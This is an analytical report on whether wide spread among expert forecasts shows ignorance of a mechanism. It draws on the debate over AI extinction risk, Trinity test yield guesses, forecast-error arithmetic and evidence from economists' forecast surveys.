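# Does wide disagreement among expert forecasters show that nobody understands the mechanism?

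## The inference from disagreement to ignorance

Expert forecasts of a new technology often differ widely. For advanced artificial intelligence, experts now give arrival dates that range from a few years away to never. The distance between forecasts is their spread, which economists also call disagreement or dispersion. A wide spread can lead people to conclude that none of the experts really understands how the technology works. Some take that as a reason for alarm, others as a reason to stop listening to experts.

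A current version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. In the book's online supplement, under the title *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they write, "Lack of expert consensus is a sign of an immature technical field." They note that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%, and that more than 300 AI scientists signed a 2023 statement on the risk, while the prominent researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng take the opposite view. Hinton and LeCun shared a Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, who also warns about superintelligence, for the research that set off the modern AI boom. Yudkowsky and Soares think that experts in a mature field do not normally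 split like this over how a machine works. They say the split fits better with their picture of AI as a field in an early, "alchemy-like" state.

They contrast AI with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Roughly 100 out of 100 of its scientists, they write, would have said that global thermonuclear war carried a substantial risk of global catastrophe. This is a guess, since nobody took such a poll, and it concerns the effects of a war rather than how a bomb works. They argue that a field's immaturity is usually a sign of safety, because physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near able to destroy a city, and nobody can build a nuclear bomb without understanding it in detail. AI is an exception, in their view, because companies "grow" their systems and can get them to work without understanding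 their insides. They ask the reader to imagine physicists growing bigger and bigger bombs in the same way, while two-thirds of the most decorated among them warn of radiation that would kill distant civilians and the other third call the idea ridiculous.

That argument has two steps, one from disagreement to immaturity and one from immaturity to danger. The second rests on how companies make AI, and a reader could accept it without accepting the first. Yudkowsky and Soares claim less for the first step than their headline suggests. They say that the mere existence of disagreement does not establish the book's thesis, and that explanations of why experts disagree should be an afterthought. They say readers should look at the arguments on both sides and judge for themselves.

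*Epistemic responsibility in the face of a pandemic* calls judging the debate for oneself the least palatable response to conflicting expert testimony. Laypeople rarely have the specialised knowledge needed to settle the dispute, and they tend to think they understand everyday and scientific mechanisms much better than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. If this is right, it matters a good deal how much a non-expert can learn from the disagreement alone.

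### Spread, uncertainty and understanding

Suppose three repairers estimate how much longer the same old washing machine will run. One says a year, one says four years and one says ten. Each has given a point forecast, which is a single number or date, and the spread runs from one year to ten. A fourth repairer gives a 20% chance that the machine fails within a year, a 50% chance that it fails between one and five years from now, and a 30% chance that it lasts longer. This is a density forecast, which attaches a probability to each possible outcome. A forecaster's uncertainty is the width of their own range of outcomes.

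The spread among forecasts can understate or overstate how uncertain each forecaster is. All the repairers might say "four years" when one means three to five and another means anything from one to fifteen, so there is plenty of uncertainty but no spread. Or each might be quite sure of a different number. Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, drew this distinction for economists, defining consensus as the degree of agreement among different people's point predictions of the same target, and uncertainty as the diffuseness of the probability distributions behind them. In their survey data on inflation and national output, the spread of the point forecasts tended to understate the uncertainty. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which forecasters disagree more about where inflation is going when it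 is below its target, but each remains as confident as before.

Probabilities of catastrophe are especially hard to interpret. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% figure inside an AI lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. The same article gives Hinton's estimate of extinction as 10% to 20%, while Yudkowsky and Soares report his "independent personal assessment" as above 50%, so estimates attributed to one person can apparently differ by a fair amount.

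Understanding a mechanism means being able to say correctly what would happen if someone changed a part, and which parts of the explanation are still missing. Washing machine repairers who disagree about how long a machine will last all know that if they take off the drive belt, the motor will run and the drum will stand still. They disagree about the machine's remaining life because it depends on how the owner loads it, the hardness of the water and luck. Three neighbours who have never seen the inside of a washing machine might all say "ten years" because they remember the same advertisement. Their forecasts agree more closely than the repairers' do, even though only the repairers could fix the machine.

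### Three claims and their reverse

"The experts disagree, so they don't understand it" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The weakest claim is that a wide spread is *some* evidence of poor understanding. This requires only that wide spreads are more common where experts understand the mechanism poorly than where they understand it well. The idea has a precedent in the work of Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who described an immature science as one that lacks consensus, with rival schools arguing over fundamentals (see the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*). But inferring immaturity from disagreement is less safe than inferring disagreement from immaturity, because on Kuhn's account mature sciences also go through revolutions, in which competent people rationally disagree about which theory should replace the old one.

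A stronger claim is that the spread shows that the *typical* expert understands poorly. There is a bit of arithmetic in its favour: if ten experts name ten different years, at least nine of them are wrong about the year. Being wrong about the year is not the same as being wrong about the mechanism, though, and a spread may mark a hard question instead of poor forecasters. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) has a neat illustration, in which a council of AI advisors forecast price movements. Where the advisors disagreed least, their average error was 10.31 percentage points; where they disagreed most, it was 21.05. That looks like a mark against the advisors who disagreed. But the error of a mechanical guess that prices would not move at all rose almost identically, from 9.89 to 21.15. Much of the extra error came from prices that went on to move further, and the advisors did no worse against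 the mechanical guess when they disagreed than when they agreed. (They lost to it narrowly where they disagreed least and beat it by a tenth of a point where they disagreed most, so nobody should mistake them for a panel of experts.)

The strongest claim is that *nobody* understands the mechanism. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, comes close to it in *No One Knows Anything About AI*. Newport contrasted a chief executive's boast that AI tools had cut programmers' tasks from three or four days to one hour with a trial by the evaluation group METR, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI than without. Newport concluded that all of this is "too new for anyone to really understand". AI tools have improved enormously since then, but this form of argument is still common. It assumes that anyone who did understand would by now have convinced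 the others. Without that assumption, one forecaster could be right for the right reasons while the others are wrong.

The Manhattan Project is evidence against inferring ignorance from disagreement, because its scientists disagreed widely about how their device would perform and it still worked on its first test. Physicists had already been divided over the chain reaction itself between 1939 and 1942. Before the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, some project scientists predicted a yield below one kiloton of TNT, some went as high as 45, and some wondered whether the device would work at all (Hutterer, 2022, *Revising Trinity*). *Los Alamos*, a history on Atomic Archive, describes a betting pool in which Edward Teller chose about 45,000 tons and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reputedly chose 200, a 225-fold difference. Six days before the test, the laboratory's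 most probable figure was 4,000 tons. The newest analysis of glass from the site puts the true yield at 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

Also, not every entry in the pool reflected what the entrant believed. The physicist I. I. Rabi won with 18,000 tons, which he picked only because other people had taken all the low numbers. Experts' beliefs can differ much less than their forecasts do, because some experts may be answering different questions or giving numbers they don't believe.

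The scientists who built the first atomic bombs partly understood them. Frederick Reines, a physicist who heard a briefing just before the Trinity test on what was and was not known, remembered that "it seemed as though we didn't know anything". But the scientists were more uncertain about one bomb than the other. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they expected about 15 kilotons from the uranium bomb, and between a few hundred tons and 5 kilotons from the plutonium one, the type fired at Trinity. They also doubted different parts of the plutonium device. George Kistiakowsky, whose division made the explosive lenses that set it off, trusted the lenses but had "absolutely no confidence" in the physicists' calculations of the yield. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, the physicists took the opposite position. Such a laboratory could collectively understand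 a device even if each member understood little of it.

A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the Trinity scientists mostly disagreed about how big the explosion would be, whereas AI scientists disagree about whether there is a serious danger at all. That is a fair distinction, but it means that the inference to ignorance depends on what the experts disagree about, and wide disagreement alone is not enough to support it.

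The reverse claim is that agreement shows understanding. Bertrand Russell held a related but more moderate view. In a passage reprinted in Patheos' *Skepticism and Consensus*, he told non-experts to accept a unanimous expert opinion as more likely to be right than its opposite. Russell (1928), in *Sceptical Essays*, added that when experts agree, nobody can hold the opposite opinion to be certain, and that when they disagree, a non-expert can regard no opinion as certain. These rules concern how confident an outsider should be and leave open how well the experts understand the subject. The full reverse claim fails in a model from *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). As forecasters' shared information ages, their forecasts converge on the same long-run average, so they increasingly agree while each forecast becomes more uncertain.

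### The inference as a likelihood ratio

The natural measure of how strong the evidence is for a claim is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim before seeing the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

Take a reader who thinks it equally likely that the experts do and do not understand some mechanism. Suppose that a wide spread is 70% likely if they do not understand it and 40% likely if they do. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, so even odds become odds of 1.75 to 1, and

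P(not understood | wide spread) = (0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.64.

The spread has moved the reader from 50% to about 64%, which is a real change but not nearly enough to conclude that nobody understands the mechanism. To reach 95% from even odds, the ratio would have to be 19, which means that wide spreads would have to occur in fewer than 4% of the cases where experts do understand. With the same ratio of 1.75, a reader who begins at 20% ends at about 30%, and one who begins at 80% ends at about 88%, so most of the gap between them comes from where they started.

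The same figures also support an inference from agreement to understanding. If a wide spread is 70% likely without understanding and 40% likely with it, then agreement is 30% likely without understanding and 60% likely with it, so agreement raises the probability of understanding from 50% to 67%. Both inferences weaken if the experts who do not understand the mechanism copy one another and therefore produce a wide spread only half the time. A wide spread then raises the probability that the mechanism is not understood from 50% to only 56%, and agreement raises the probability that it is understood to only 55%.

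Yudkowsky and Soares in effect argue that the 40% is much too high, because disagreement on this scale is not normal in a mature field. Some evidence supports them. In *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences*, Fanelli and Glänzel (2013) measured nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines for indirect signs of consensus, such as larger teams, shorter articles and shared references. The biological sciences mostly fell between the physical and the social sciences, as expected if consensus shrinks when the subject matter gets more complex. But Fanelli and Glänzel also report Cole's (1983) argument that physics has a more solid core of textbook knowledge, while consensus at the research front is equally low in every discipline. A later review concluded that the evidence was against Cole. If Cole was even partly right, forecasts of machines that nobody has built yet are a poor way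 to tell mature fields from immature ones, because such forecasts belong to the research front and not to textbook knowledge.

Other causes of disagreement also raise the 40%. *Public perceptions of expert disagreement* (Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) lists six reasons a layperson might infer for conflicting expert forecasts: the subject is too complex, it is too random, the experts lack knowledge, they are incompetent, they are biased, or they will not admit uncertainty. Only one of these, lack of knowledge, is ignorance of the causes. In the paper's survey of 342 Americans about 56 forecasts, most people blamed incompetence or bias, and only the more educated and cognitively able pointed to complexity and randomness. *Why do scientists disagree?* notes that several causes can operate in the same dispute.

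The spread of forecasts also depends on whose forecasts are included. *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), which compared climate scientists and climate policy experts with non-experts, suggests that the public may see a dispute among experts where people in the field do not. For some questions about the long-run future of AI, it is hard to say who the experts are. According to Cold Takes, a blog on such questions, no field of specialists is devoted to them.

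The 70% and the 40% will differ from one technology to the next, depending on what the forecasters were asked, what they stood to gain from their answers, and how much of the outcome was luck. The rest of this report examines these factors.

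## The mathematics of spread, error and uncertainty

The spread of a set of forecasts constrains the size of the forecasters' errors by arithmetic alone, regardless of who made the forecasts or why. Inferring the forecasters' uncertainty from the spread requires assumptions about where their forecasts come from, and inferring from that uncertainty how well they understand the mechanism requires further assumptions.

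### Spread and error

Suppose five experts forecast how many years it will take before a new machine works, and they say 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75. The mean forecast is 30 years. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and their mean. Here the differences are −25, −20, −10, 10 and 45. Their squares add up to 3,250, so the variance is 3,250 / 5 = 650.

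Let t be the true number of years, x one expert's forecast and m the mean forecast. The expert's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t).

Squaring this gives (x − m)² + (m − t)² + 2(x − m)(m − t). Now average over all the experts. The last term disappears, because distances from a mean always add up to zero, which leaves

average squared error = squared error of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

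If the machine works after 20 years, for example, the five errors are 15, 10, 0, 20 and 55 years. The average of their squares is 750. Of this, 100 is the squared error of the mean forecast, which was off by ten years, and the other 650 comes from the spread.

The squared error of the mean forecast cannot be negative, so the average squared error is at least 650, whatever the truth turns out to be. The experts' typical error, measured as a root mean square, is therefore at least √650, or about 25.5 years, and anybody can calculate this before the machine exists. This is a solid reason to treat a wide spread as a bad sign.

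But this result is about the average expert. If the truth is 20 years, one of the five is exactly right, however wrong the other four are. The spread sets a minimum for the average error but not for the best forecaster's error, so it cannot support the claim that *nobody* knows.

Root-mean-square error can be a misleading measure of the "typical" error because squaring gives outliers a lot of weight. The expert who said 75 accounts for 2,025 of the 3,250 in the sum of squared deviations, and without that expert the floor drops from 25 years to about 13. If the machine works after twelve and a half years, three of the five experts are within seven and a half years of the truth, although the root-mean-square error is 31 years. If the errors are averaged without squaring, the floor is 20 years.

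Nobody can average a forecast of "never" with forecasts of 5 and 10. A survey can avoid this problem by asking each expert for the probability that the machine will work by a certain date, and counting the outcome as 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The identity then holds for the probabilities. Three experts who say 90%, 50% and 10% have a variance of about 0.107. If the machine does work by that date, their average squared error is about 0.357, which is the squared error of the mean forecast (0.25) plus the variance.

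The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance. Scott Page, who writes about the value of diversity in groups, calls this rearrangement of the identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that more diverse groups are more accurate only when the groups being compared have the same average error, and adding diversity often raises the average error. If a sixth expert joins the panel and forecasts 150 years, the variance roughly quadruples, to about 2,540. If the truth is 20 years, the error of the mean forecast rises from 10 years to 30.

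The identity also does not reveal a cause. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls it a tautology that would hold even if the experts' weights in pounds were treated as estimates of the price of oil. The essay adds that whether averaging opinions beats choosing one at random depends on how one measures error. For example, if two students overestimate an answer by 1 and 9, and a professor deducts the square root of each student's error from their grade, they lose 1 and 3 marks, or 2 on average. If both hand in the average of their answers, they are off by 5 and lose 2.24 marks each. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* proves that the exact identity holds only for Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared error.

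### Common shocks

Few surveys ask forecasters how uncertain they are, so economists have often used the spread as a substitute. Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng (2010), in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement*, worked out what is missing from the substitute. They divide each forecaster's error into two parts:

forecast error = common shock + individual error.

The common shock is the effect of later events that no forecaster could have foreseen, such as a war, a bankruptcy or a lucky discovery. It changes the outcome, so it adds the same amount to every forecaster's error. The individual error comes from a forecaster's information and judgement. Lahiri and Sheng assume that both parts average out to zero over many forecasts, and that each forecaster's individual error is unrelated to other forecasters' individual errors and to the common shock.

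Under these assumptions the variance of a forecaster's error is the variance of the common shock plus the variance of the individual error. When we compare two people's forecasts, however, the common shock cancels, because it has not happened yet and is in neither forecast. The spread therefore reflects only the individual errors, and on average

uncertainty = spread + variance of the common shocks.

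"Uncertainty" here means the squared error a forecaster should expect. The range a forecaster would state matches it only if they judge their own accuracy correctly.

Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, had already derived an equation of the same form for stock analysts who forecast company earnings. They also write it as

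spread = uncertainty × (1 − consensus),

where consensus is the fraction of the uncertainty that the analysts have in common. If nine-tenths of the uncertainty is common to everyone, the spread is a tenth of the uncertainty. A spread can therefore widen because the analysts have become more uncertain, or because they have come to rely more on separate sources, and in the latter case their mean forecast may well have improved. Separate errors tend to cancel in an average, while an error that everyone shares stays in the mean however many forecasters join the panel.

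The gap between spread and uncertainty grows with the horizon, the time between the forecast and the event. In Lahiri and Sheng's model, the common shock is the sum of all the shocks during that time, and when the shocks are independent, their variances add. Suppose a panel forecasts how many kilometres of a railway tunnel crews will have dug by a certain date. The forecasters' individual errors have a variance of 4, and floods, strikes and budget cuts together add a variance of 1 each year. For a forecast one year ahead, uncertainty is 4 + 1 = 5, and the spread accounts for 80% of it. For a forecast twelve years ahead, uncertainty is 4 + 12 = 16, and the spread accounts for 25%.

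In real data the spread often widens with the horizon too, so its share of the uncertainty may fall more slowly than in the tunnel example. If the quantity tends to return to a long-run average, old shocks fade, so the variance of the accumulated shocks levels off and the gap stops growing. Still, forecasts of new technologies often look decades ahead, which gives shocks plenty of time to build up.

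It is a strong assumption that individual errors are unconnected. If forecasters trained at the same places and read the same papers, they will share some of their errors. When the correlation between any two forecasters' individual errors is one half, the spread reflects only half of the individual variance. The other half doesn't show up in the spread, just as a common shock doesn't. *When AI Advisors Agree* raises a similar doubt about AI forecasters, since advisors made by giving one language model different prompts may not behave like independently trained ones.

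If all the experts have misjudged the strength of a material, they have misunderstood something about the mechanism, whereas a war that closes the laboratory doesn't show any misunderstanding. Neither the shared mistake nor the unforeseeable event adds anything to the spread of their forecasts.

### Agreement through shared ignorance

Barron and colleagues' model also shows how the spread changes as forecasters learn. Each forecaster has public evidence, which everyone sees, and private evidence, which nobody else sees. The precision of a piece of evidence is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so precise evidence has a small error. The public evidence has precision p, and every forecaster's private evidence has the same precision q.

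The best estimate weights each source by its precision:

forecast = (p × public estimate + q × private estimate) / (p + q).

Precisions add when independent sources are combined in this way, so the forecaster's uncertainty is 1/(p + q). Forecasts differ from one another only through the private estimates. Each of those has an error variance of 1/q and a weight of q/(p + q) in the forecast, and squaring the weight gives

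spread = (q/(p + q))² × 1/q = q/(p + q)².

In the following table, p is fixed at 1 and the private precision increases. The last column is the expected squared error of the mean forecast for a very large panel.

| Private precision q | Uncertainty | Spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The forecasters in the top row have no private evidence. They all repeat the public estimate, so they agree perfectly, even though they are more uncertain than the forecasters in the other two rows. In the middle row everyone has learned something, which halves their uncertainty but makes them disagree. In the bottom row everyone knows a good deal, so their private estimates are all close to the truth and therefore to one another. The spread is widest when q = p, which is a state of partial knowledge.

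Because the spread first rises and then falls, the same spread can occur at two very different levels of uncertainty. Private precisions of 1/9 and 9 both give a spread of 0.09, but the uncertainty is 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell which case applies.

Badidi (2026), in *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News*, extends the model to panels that mix experienced and inexperienced analysts. The experienced analysts have better private information and rely less on public information. Adding them to a panel of beginners widens the spread at first, because fewer people repeat the public estimate, and narrows it later, once most of the panel has precise information. In data on American economic announcements, the spread peaks when about 60% of the panel is experienced. A narrow spread is therefore a good sign in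 an experienced panel but a poor one in a panel of beginners, so it helps to know who the forecasters are before interpreting their agreement.

Better public evidence, by contrast, reduces both uncertainty and spread. With q = 1, raising p from 1 to 9 cuts the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.1 and the spread from 0.25 to 0.01. A published experiment or a working prototype might have this effect. In this model, the spread equals the uncertainty, as the popular reading assumes, only when forecasters share no evidence and p is zero.

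The likelihood ratio in the previous section used invented figures that made a wide spread more likely when experts do not understand the mechanism (70%) than when they do (40%). That ordering is reasonable when comparing partial knowledge with thorough knowledge, but the model reverses it when comparing partial knowledge with almost none. In that case, a wide spread is evidence that at least some people have learned something.

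Old data can also produce agreement without knowledge. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* models forecasters who use the same correct method but last saw the facts at different times. The expected squared difference between two of their forecasts equals the extra expected squared error of the person with the older data. Their disagreement therefore measures what only one of them knows and does not measure what neither knows.

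For example, suppose a quantity keeps 85% of its distance from a long-run average each month and also receives a random monthly shock with a variance of 1. If one forecaster has today's data and the other has data from three months ago, their uncertainties are 0 and 2.24, and their expected squared disagreement is 2.24. If their data are ten and thirteen months old, their uncertainties are 3.46 and 3.55, but their expected squared disagreement is only 0.09. The disagreement shrinks because the quantity tends to return to its long-run average. If it had no such tendency, the expected squared disagreement would be 3 in both cases. Inflation plausibly has a long-run average, but it is less clear what the equivalent would be for the date of an invention, so this source of false agreement may matter less for new technologies.

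### When the signal model holds

The formulas for p and q hold under fairly strict conditions: errors follow a normal distribution, private errors are independent of one another, and every forecaster reports an honest best estimate. Any information that two forecasters share must also be shared by all the others, which Barron and colleagues call their only strong assumption. That assumption could fail for a technology under development, where members of one laboratory may share unpublished results that a rival laboratory has never seen. The forecasts would then form clusters, and there would be fewer independent opinions than forecasters.

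The model also assumes that all the forecasters start from the same prior beliefs, interpret evidence in the same way and know how reliable it is. In that sense, they all understand how the evidence bears on the outcome. Their forecasts differ because they have seen different data, so a spread of 0.25 in the table involves no dispute about the mechanism.

In *Why do Forecasters Disagree?*, Patton and Timmermann (2010) use the forecast horizon to separate differences in information from differences in belief. They estimate that less than a third of the effect of news about the current economy remains after two years, so forecasters who differed only in their information should converge at long horizons. In fact, forecasters disagree most at long horizons, and the same people tend to stay optimistic or pessimistic from year to year. Patton and Timmermann conclude that the forecasters have different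 prior beliefs or different models of the economy.

There is also a limit on how often experts can disagree sharply if they differ only in what they have seen. *Contradictory predictions* (2019) proves an exact bound for two experts who have different information but share a worldview, meaning that they would reach the same conclusion if each knew everything the other knows. A rough version of the argument assumes that events to which either expert gives a probability of 95% or more fail to happen at most 5% of the time, and that events to which either gives 5% or less happen at most 5% of the time. Whenever one says 95% and the other says 5%, one of them will be wrong in this way. Each can be wrong in this way on at most 5% of all questions, so they can disagree this sharply on at most 10% of questions.

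If two experts clash more often than that, they have different worldviews, or one or both of them misjudge how reliable their own probabilities are. A single famous clash is much weaker evidence, since people may have heard of the question because the experts clashed over it.

### Four combinations of spread and uncertainty

Zarnowitz and Lambros's distinction between the spread of point forecasts and the uncertainty behind them allows four combinations.

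| | Each forecaster has a narrow range | Each forecaster has a wide range |
|---|---|---|
| **Low spread** | Astronomers forecast the time of the next eclipse | Statisticians forecast the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin |
| **High spread** | Two doctors are each sure of a different diagnosis | Trinity scientists guess the yield of an untried bomb |

The astronomers have a good theory that leaves little to chance. But forecasters who all trusted the same wrong theory would also agree closely and feel confident, and nobody could tell from their forecasts alone that the theory was wrong.

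The statisticians all say 50, and all of them would be unsurprised by anything from 40 to 60. They understand the coin about as well as anyone can. Their forecasts look just like those of a panel that knows nothing and repeats a conventional figure. Liberty Street Economics' *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), written by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that most surveys collect only the point forecasts, so their readers cannot see how wide the ranges behind them are. (Where surveys do collect both, the spread turns out to be a poor guide to the uncertainty.)

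The Trinity scientists knew a lot about parts of the bomb and were unsure about the rest, so the signal model would lead us to expect a mixture of wide ranges and different guesses from them.

Suppose two doctors examine the same swollen ankle. One diagnoses a sprain and says the patient will walk normally in two weeks, while the other diagnoses a fracture and says it will take ten weeks. They have the same evidence but disagree about what is wrong with the ankle, so this is a real dispute about the mechanism. At most one diagnosis is right, but the doctor who gives it may understand the injury well.

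Confident rivals are hard to spot if someone has pooled their forecasts. When a survey averages the forecasters' probability distributions into a single one, as *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* does, the variance splits exactly:

pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the forecasters' means.

If the five experts who said 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 years are each confident, with a standard deviation of 5 years, their pooled variance is 25 + 650 = 675. If five other experts all say 30 years, each with a standard deviation of 26 years, their pooled variance is 676 + 0 = 676. The two pooled distributions may differ in shape, but they have almost the same width, even though the experts on the first panel are confident in incompatible forecasts and those on the second agree that they do not know.

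The individual ranges show, before the outcome is known, that some experts on the confident panel are badly overconfident. If the five were right about their own accuracy, their average squared error would be around 25, but the error identity guarantees that it will be at least 650. At least two of them must miss by more than 10 years, which is twice their stated standard deviation, because no 20-year period contains more than three of the five forecasts. They also break the rule from Lahiri and Sheng's model that uncertainty is never smaller than the average spread. We can't tell from the arithmetic which experts are overconfident, and one of them may have had good reasons for being sure.

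## What surveys of economists and weather models show

A few central banks ask each forecaster for both a point forecast and a density forecast. Economists can measure the spread from the point forecasts and the uncertainty from the density forecasts, and check directly whether the two rise and fall together.

The oldest of these surveys is the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which dates from the late 1960s. Each quarter about 30 people, mostly from banks and forecasting firms, give a single figure for inflation and for output growth (a point forecast), and then divide 100% among ranges such as 1% to 2% and 2% to 3% (a density forecast). The European Central Bank (ECB) has run a similar survey of about 40 forecasters since 1999, covering inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. According to Liberty Street Economics, the vast majority of the ECB's forecasters said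 in a special questionnaire that their point forecast was the mean of their density forecast.

### The American results

*A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement* (Rich and Tracy, 2018) reviews several studies of the American survey that reached different conclusions about how strongly spread and uncertainty are related. Zarnowitz and Lambros found a modest tendency for the two to rise together. Giordani and Söderlind, who added later years, found a substantial one, although Rich and Tracy, among others, question their method of estimating uncertainty for people who had used only one or two ranges. An earlier paper by Rich and Tracy found a very weak relation.

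Lahiri and Sheng, who also used the American survey, argue that the spread of forecasts is a better guide to uncertainty at short horizons than at long ones, and better in calm years than in turbulent ones.

*Survey Design and Professional Forecasters* (Knüppel and Pavlova, 2026) shows that some of the measured uncertainty comes from the questionnaire. In 2014 the organisers of the American survey halved the width of the ranges for one measure of inflation, from one percentage point to half a point, and left two other measures alone. The average number of ranges that forecasters filled in rose only from four to five, whereas a forecaster with a definite distribution in mind would have filled in about twice as many as before. Measured uncertainty about that kind of inflation fell by about a third, while uncertainty about the other two hardly changed.

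The organisers had made a similar change in 1992. Knüppel and Pavlova's list of studies whose results depend on the width of the ranges includes those by Lahiri and Sheng and by Giordani and Söderlind, as well as Rich and Tracy's earlier one. Comparing years before and after such a change is therefore less reliable than it looks. It is safer to compare short and long horizons within one survey, because forecasters fill in the same ranges for both.

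### The European results

In a 2018 paper, Rich and Tracy examined individual forecasters in the ECB survey from 1999 to 2017. They measured each forecaster's uncertainty by the width of the middle half of that person's density forecast, and disagreement by the average distance between that person's point forecast and everyone else's. They found almost no relation between the two, and disagreement explained essentially none of the variation in uncertainty after they controlled for lasting differences between forecasters and for whatever affected everyone in a given quarter.

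Another measure of disagreement compares whole density forecasts, so two people with the same point forecast can still disagree about the risks on either side of it. This measure did have a reliable but small relation to uncertainty. Some of that relation may be built in, since the measures of disagreement and uncertainty both come from the same density forecasts.

Disagreement mostly moved with events and jumped in the 2008 financial crisis, whereas uncertainty depended largely on the individual forecaster. A density forecast therefore partly reflects how cautious its author is. Rich and Tracy ranked the forecasters by uncertainty in each survey and divided them into four equal groups. In three of the four groups, a forecaster had a more than 50% chance of staying in the same group the next quarter, compared with 25% if the ranking were random.

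In European inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2013, Liberty Street Economics found essentially no correlation between the spread of forecasts and the forecasters' average uncertainty. In the years before the crisis, the correlation was negative. By the end of 2013, the spread had returned to its old level, but average uncertainty was still nearly 50% higher than before the crisis.

### Why the studies differ

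The American data include the large swings in inflation of the 1970s and early 1980s, and big movements in the spread seem to be more informative than small ones. A third survey, run by the Bank of England, fits this pattern. Rich and Tracy report that Boero, Smith and Wallis at first found little relation in it, then a strong one once the data included the financial crisis, mainly because of the quarters in which the crisis began. But turbulence alone can't explain the difference. When Rich and Tracy split their own data into the calm years before 2008 and the more volatile years after 2009, they found hardly any relation in either period. This result also gives little support to Lahiri and Sheng's view that the spread is a better guide in calm years.

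The American forecasters give their density forecasts for calendar years, so the forecast horizon shrinks from one survey to the next until a new year begins. Uncertainty and spread both tend to shrink with it, which is enough to make them move together when the quarters are pooled. The ECB survey avoids this problem by also collecting forecasts for a date that is always one year ahead.

Using European data, Binder, McElroy and Sheng found in *Term Structure of Uncertainty* that average uncertainty nearly always increases with the forecast horizon, while the spread between forecasters may rise, fall or do both. In the third quarter of 2009, after the crash, the variance of growth forecasts was 0.61 for one year ahead and 0.07 for five years ahead. Most forecasters expected growth to return to about 1.8% in the long run, so their closer agreement about 2014 doesn't seem to show that they understood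 that year's economy better than 2010's.

Individual and average data also measure different things. Suppose a recession makes every forecaster a little less sure and also pushes their forecasts apart. Average uncertainty and spread then rise together, even if the people with the most unusual forecasts are just as confident as everyone else. The American studies use averages of this kind, whereas Rich and Tracy's strictest test checks whether people with unusual forecasts are also less confident. The averages are the relevant data for judging a group's uncertainty from the spread of its forecasts, and they give mixed evidence. The relation ranges from very weak to substantial in America, and there is almost no relation in the euro area.

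Even a density forecast can be a bad measure of how far off the forecaster will be. According to Binder and colleagues, in the last quarter of 2008 the ECB's forecasters on average expected the euro-area economy to grow by 1.2% over the coming year, but it shrank by 5.5%. The average variance of their density forecasts was 0.3, or a standard deviation of about 0.55 percentage points, so the outcome was about twelve standard deviations from the average forecast. Their stated uncertainty rose only when the recession was well under way, and it stayed high after their errors had shrunk.

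### Agreement without confidence

Forecasters can agree closely with one another while each is very uncertain. At the end of 2025, nearly all the ECB's forecasters expected 2026 inflation to be close to the bank's 2% target, and the spread between their forecasts was very low. Yet the Banque de France calculates that each forecaster's own range of likely outcomes was exceptionally wide. Adjusted for the level of inflation and growth, uncertainty about both was in the top tenth of readings since 1999.

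Forecasters agree even more closely about the more distant future. In the ECB (2026) survey for the third quarter, about 65% of them forecast inflation of exactly 2.0% in 2031, up from about 55% three months earlier. War in the Middle East had disrupted energy prices that year. In the terms of the signal model, 2% is very precise public evidence of the bank's aim, and most forecasters have little private evidence about 2031 to weigh against it.

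The relation between spread and uncertainty also changes with the level of inflation. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* found that below the ECB's target, the spread widens but individual uncertainty does not increase. Above the target both increase, and the variance of individual density forecasts rises by 0.86 for every percentage point of expected overshoot. Whether spread looks like a decent substitute for uncertainty therefore depends on whether the data come from high-inflation or low-inflation years.

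Ahn and Farmer (2025), in *Disagreement About the Term Structure of Inflation Expectations*, attribute forecasters' disagreement at long horizons in normal times to different long-term beliefs about inflation. This fits Patton and Timmermann's finding that the same forecasters stay optimistic or pessimistic from year to year. It also means that more data about the present would do little to narrow this disagreement.

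### The American inflation of 1979 to 1981

Between 1979 and 1981, forecasts of American inflation spread more widely than the forecasters' own uncertainty, which should be impossible under Lahiri and Sheng's model. This resembles the case of the two confident doctors. One explanation is that the forecasters had split into groups with rival views of where inflation was going.

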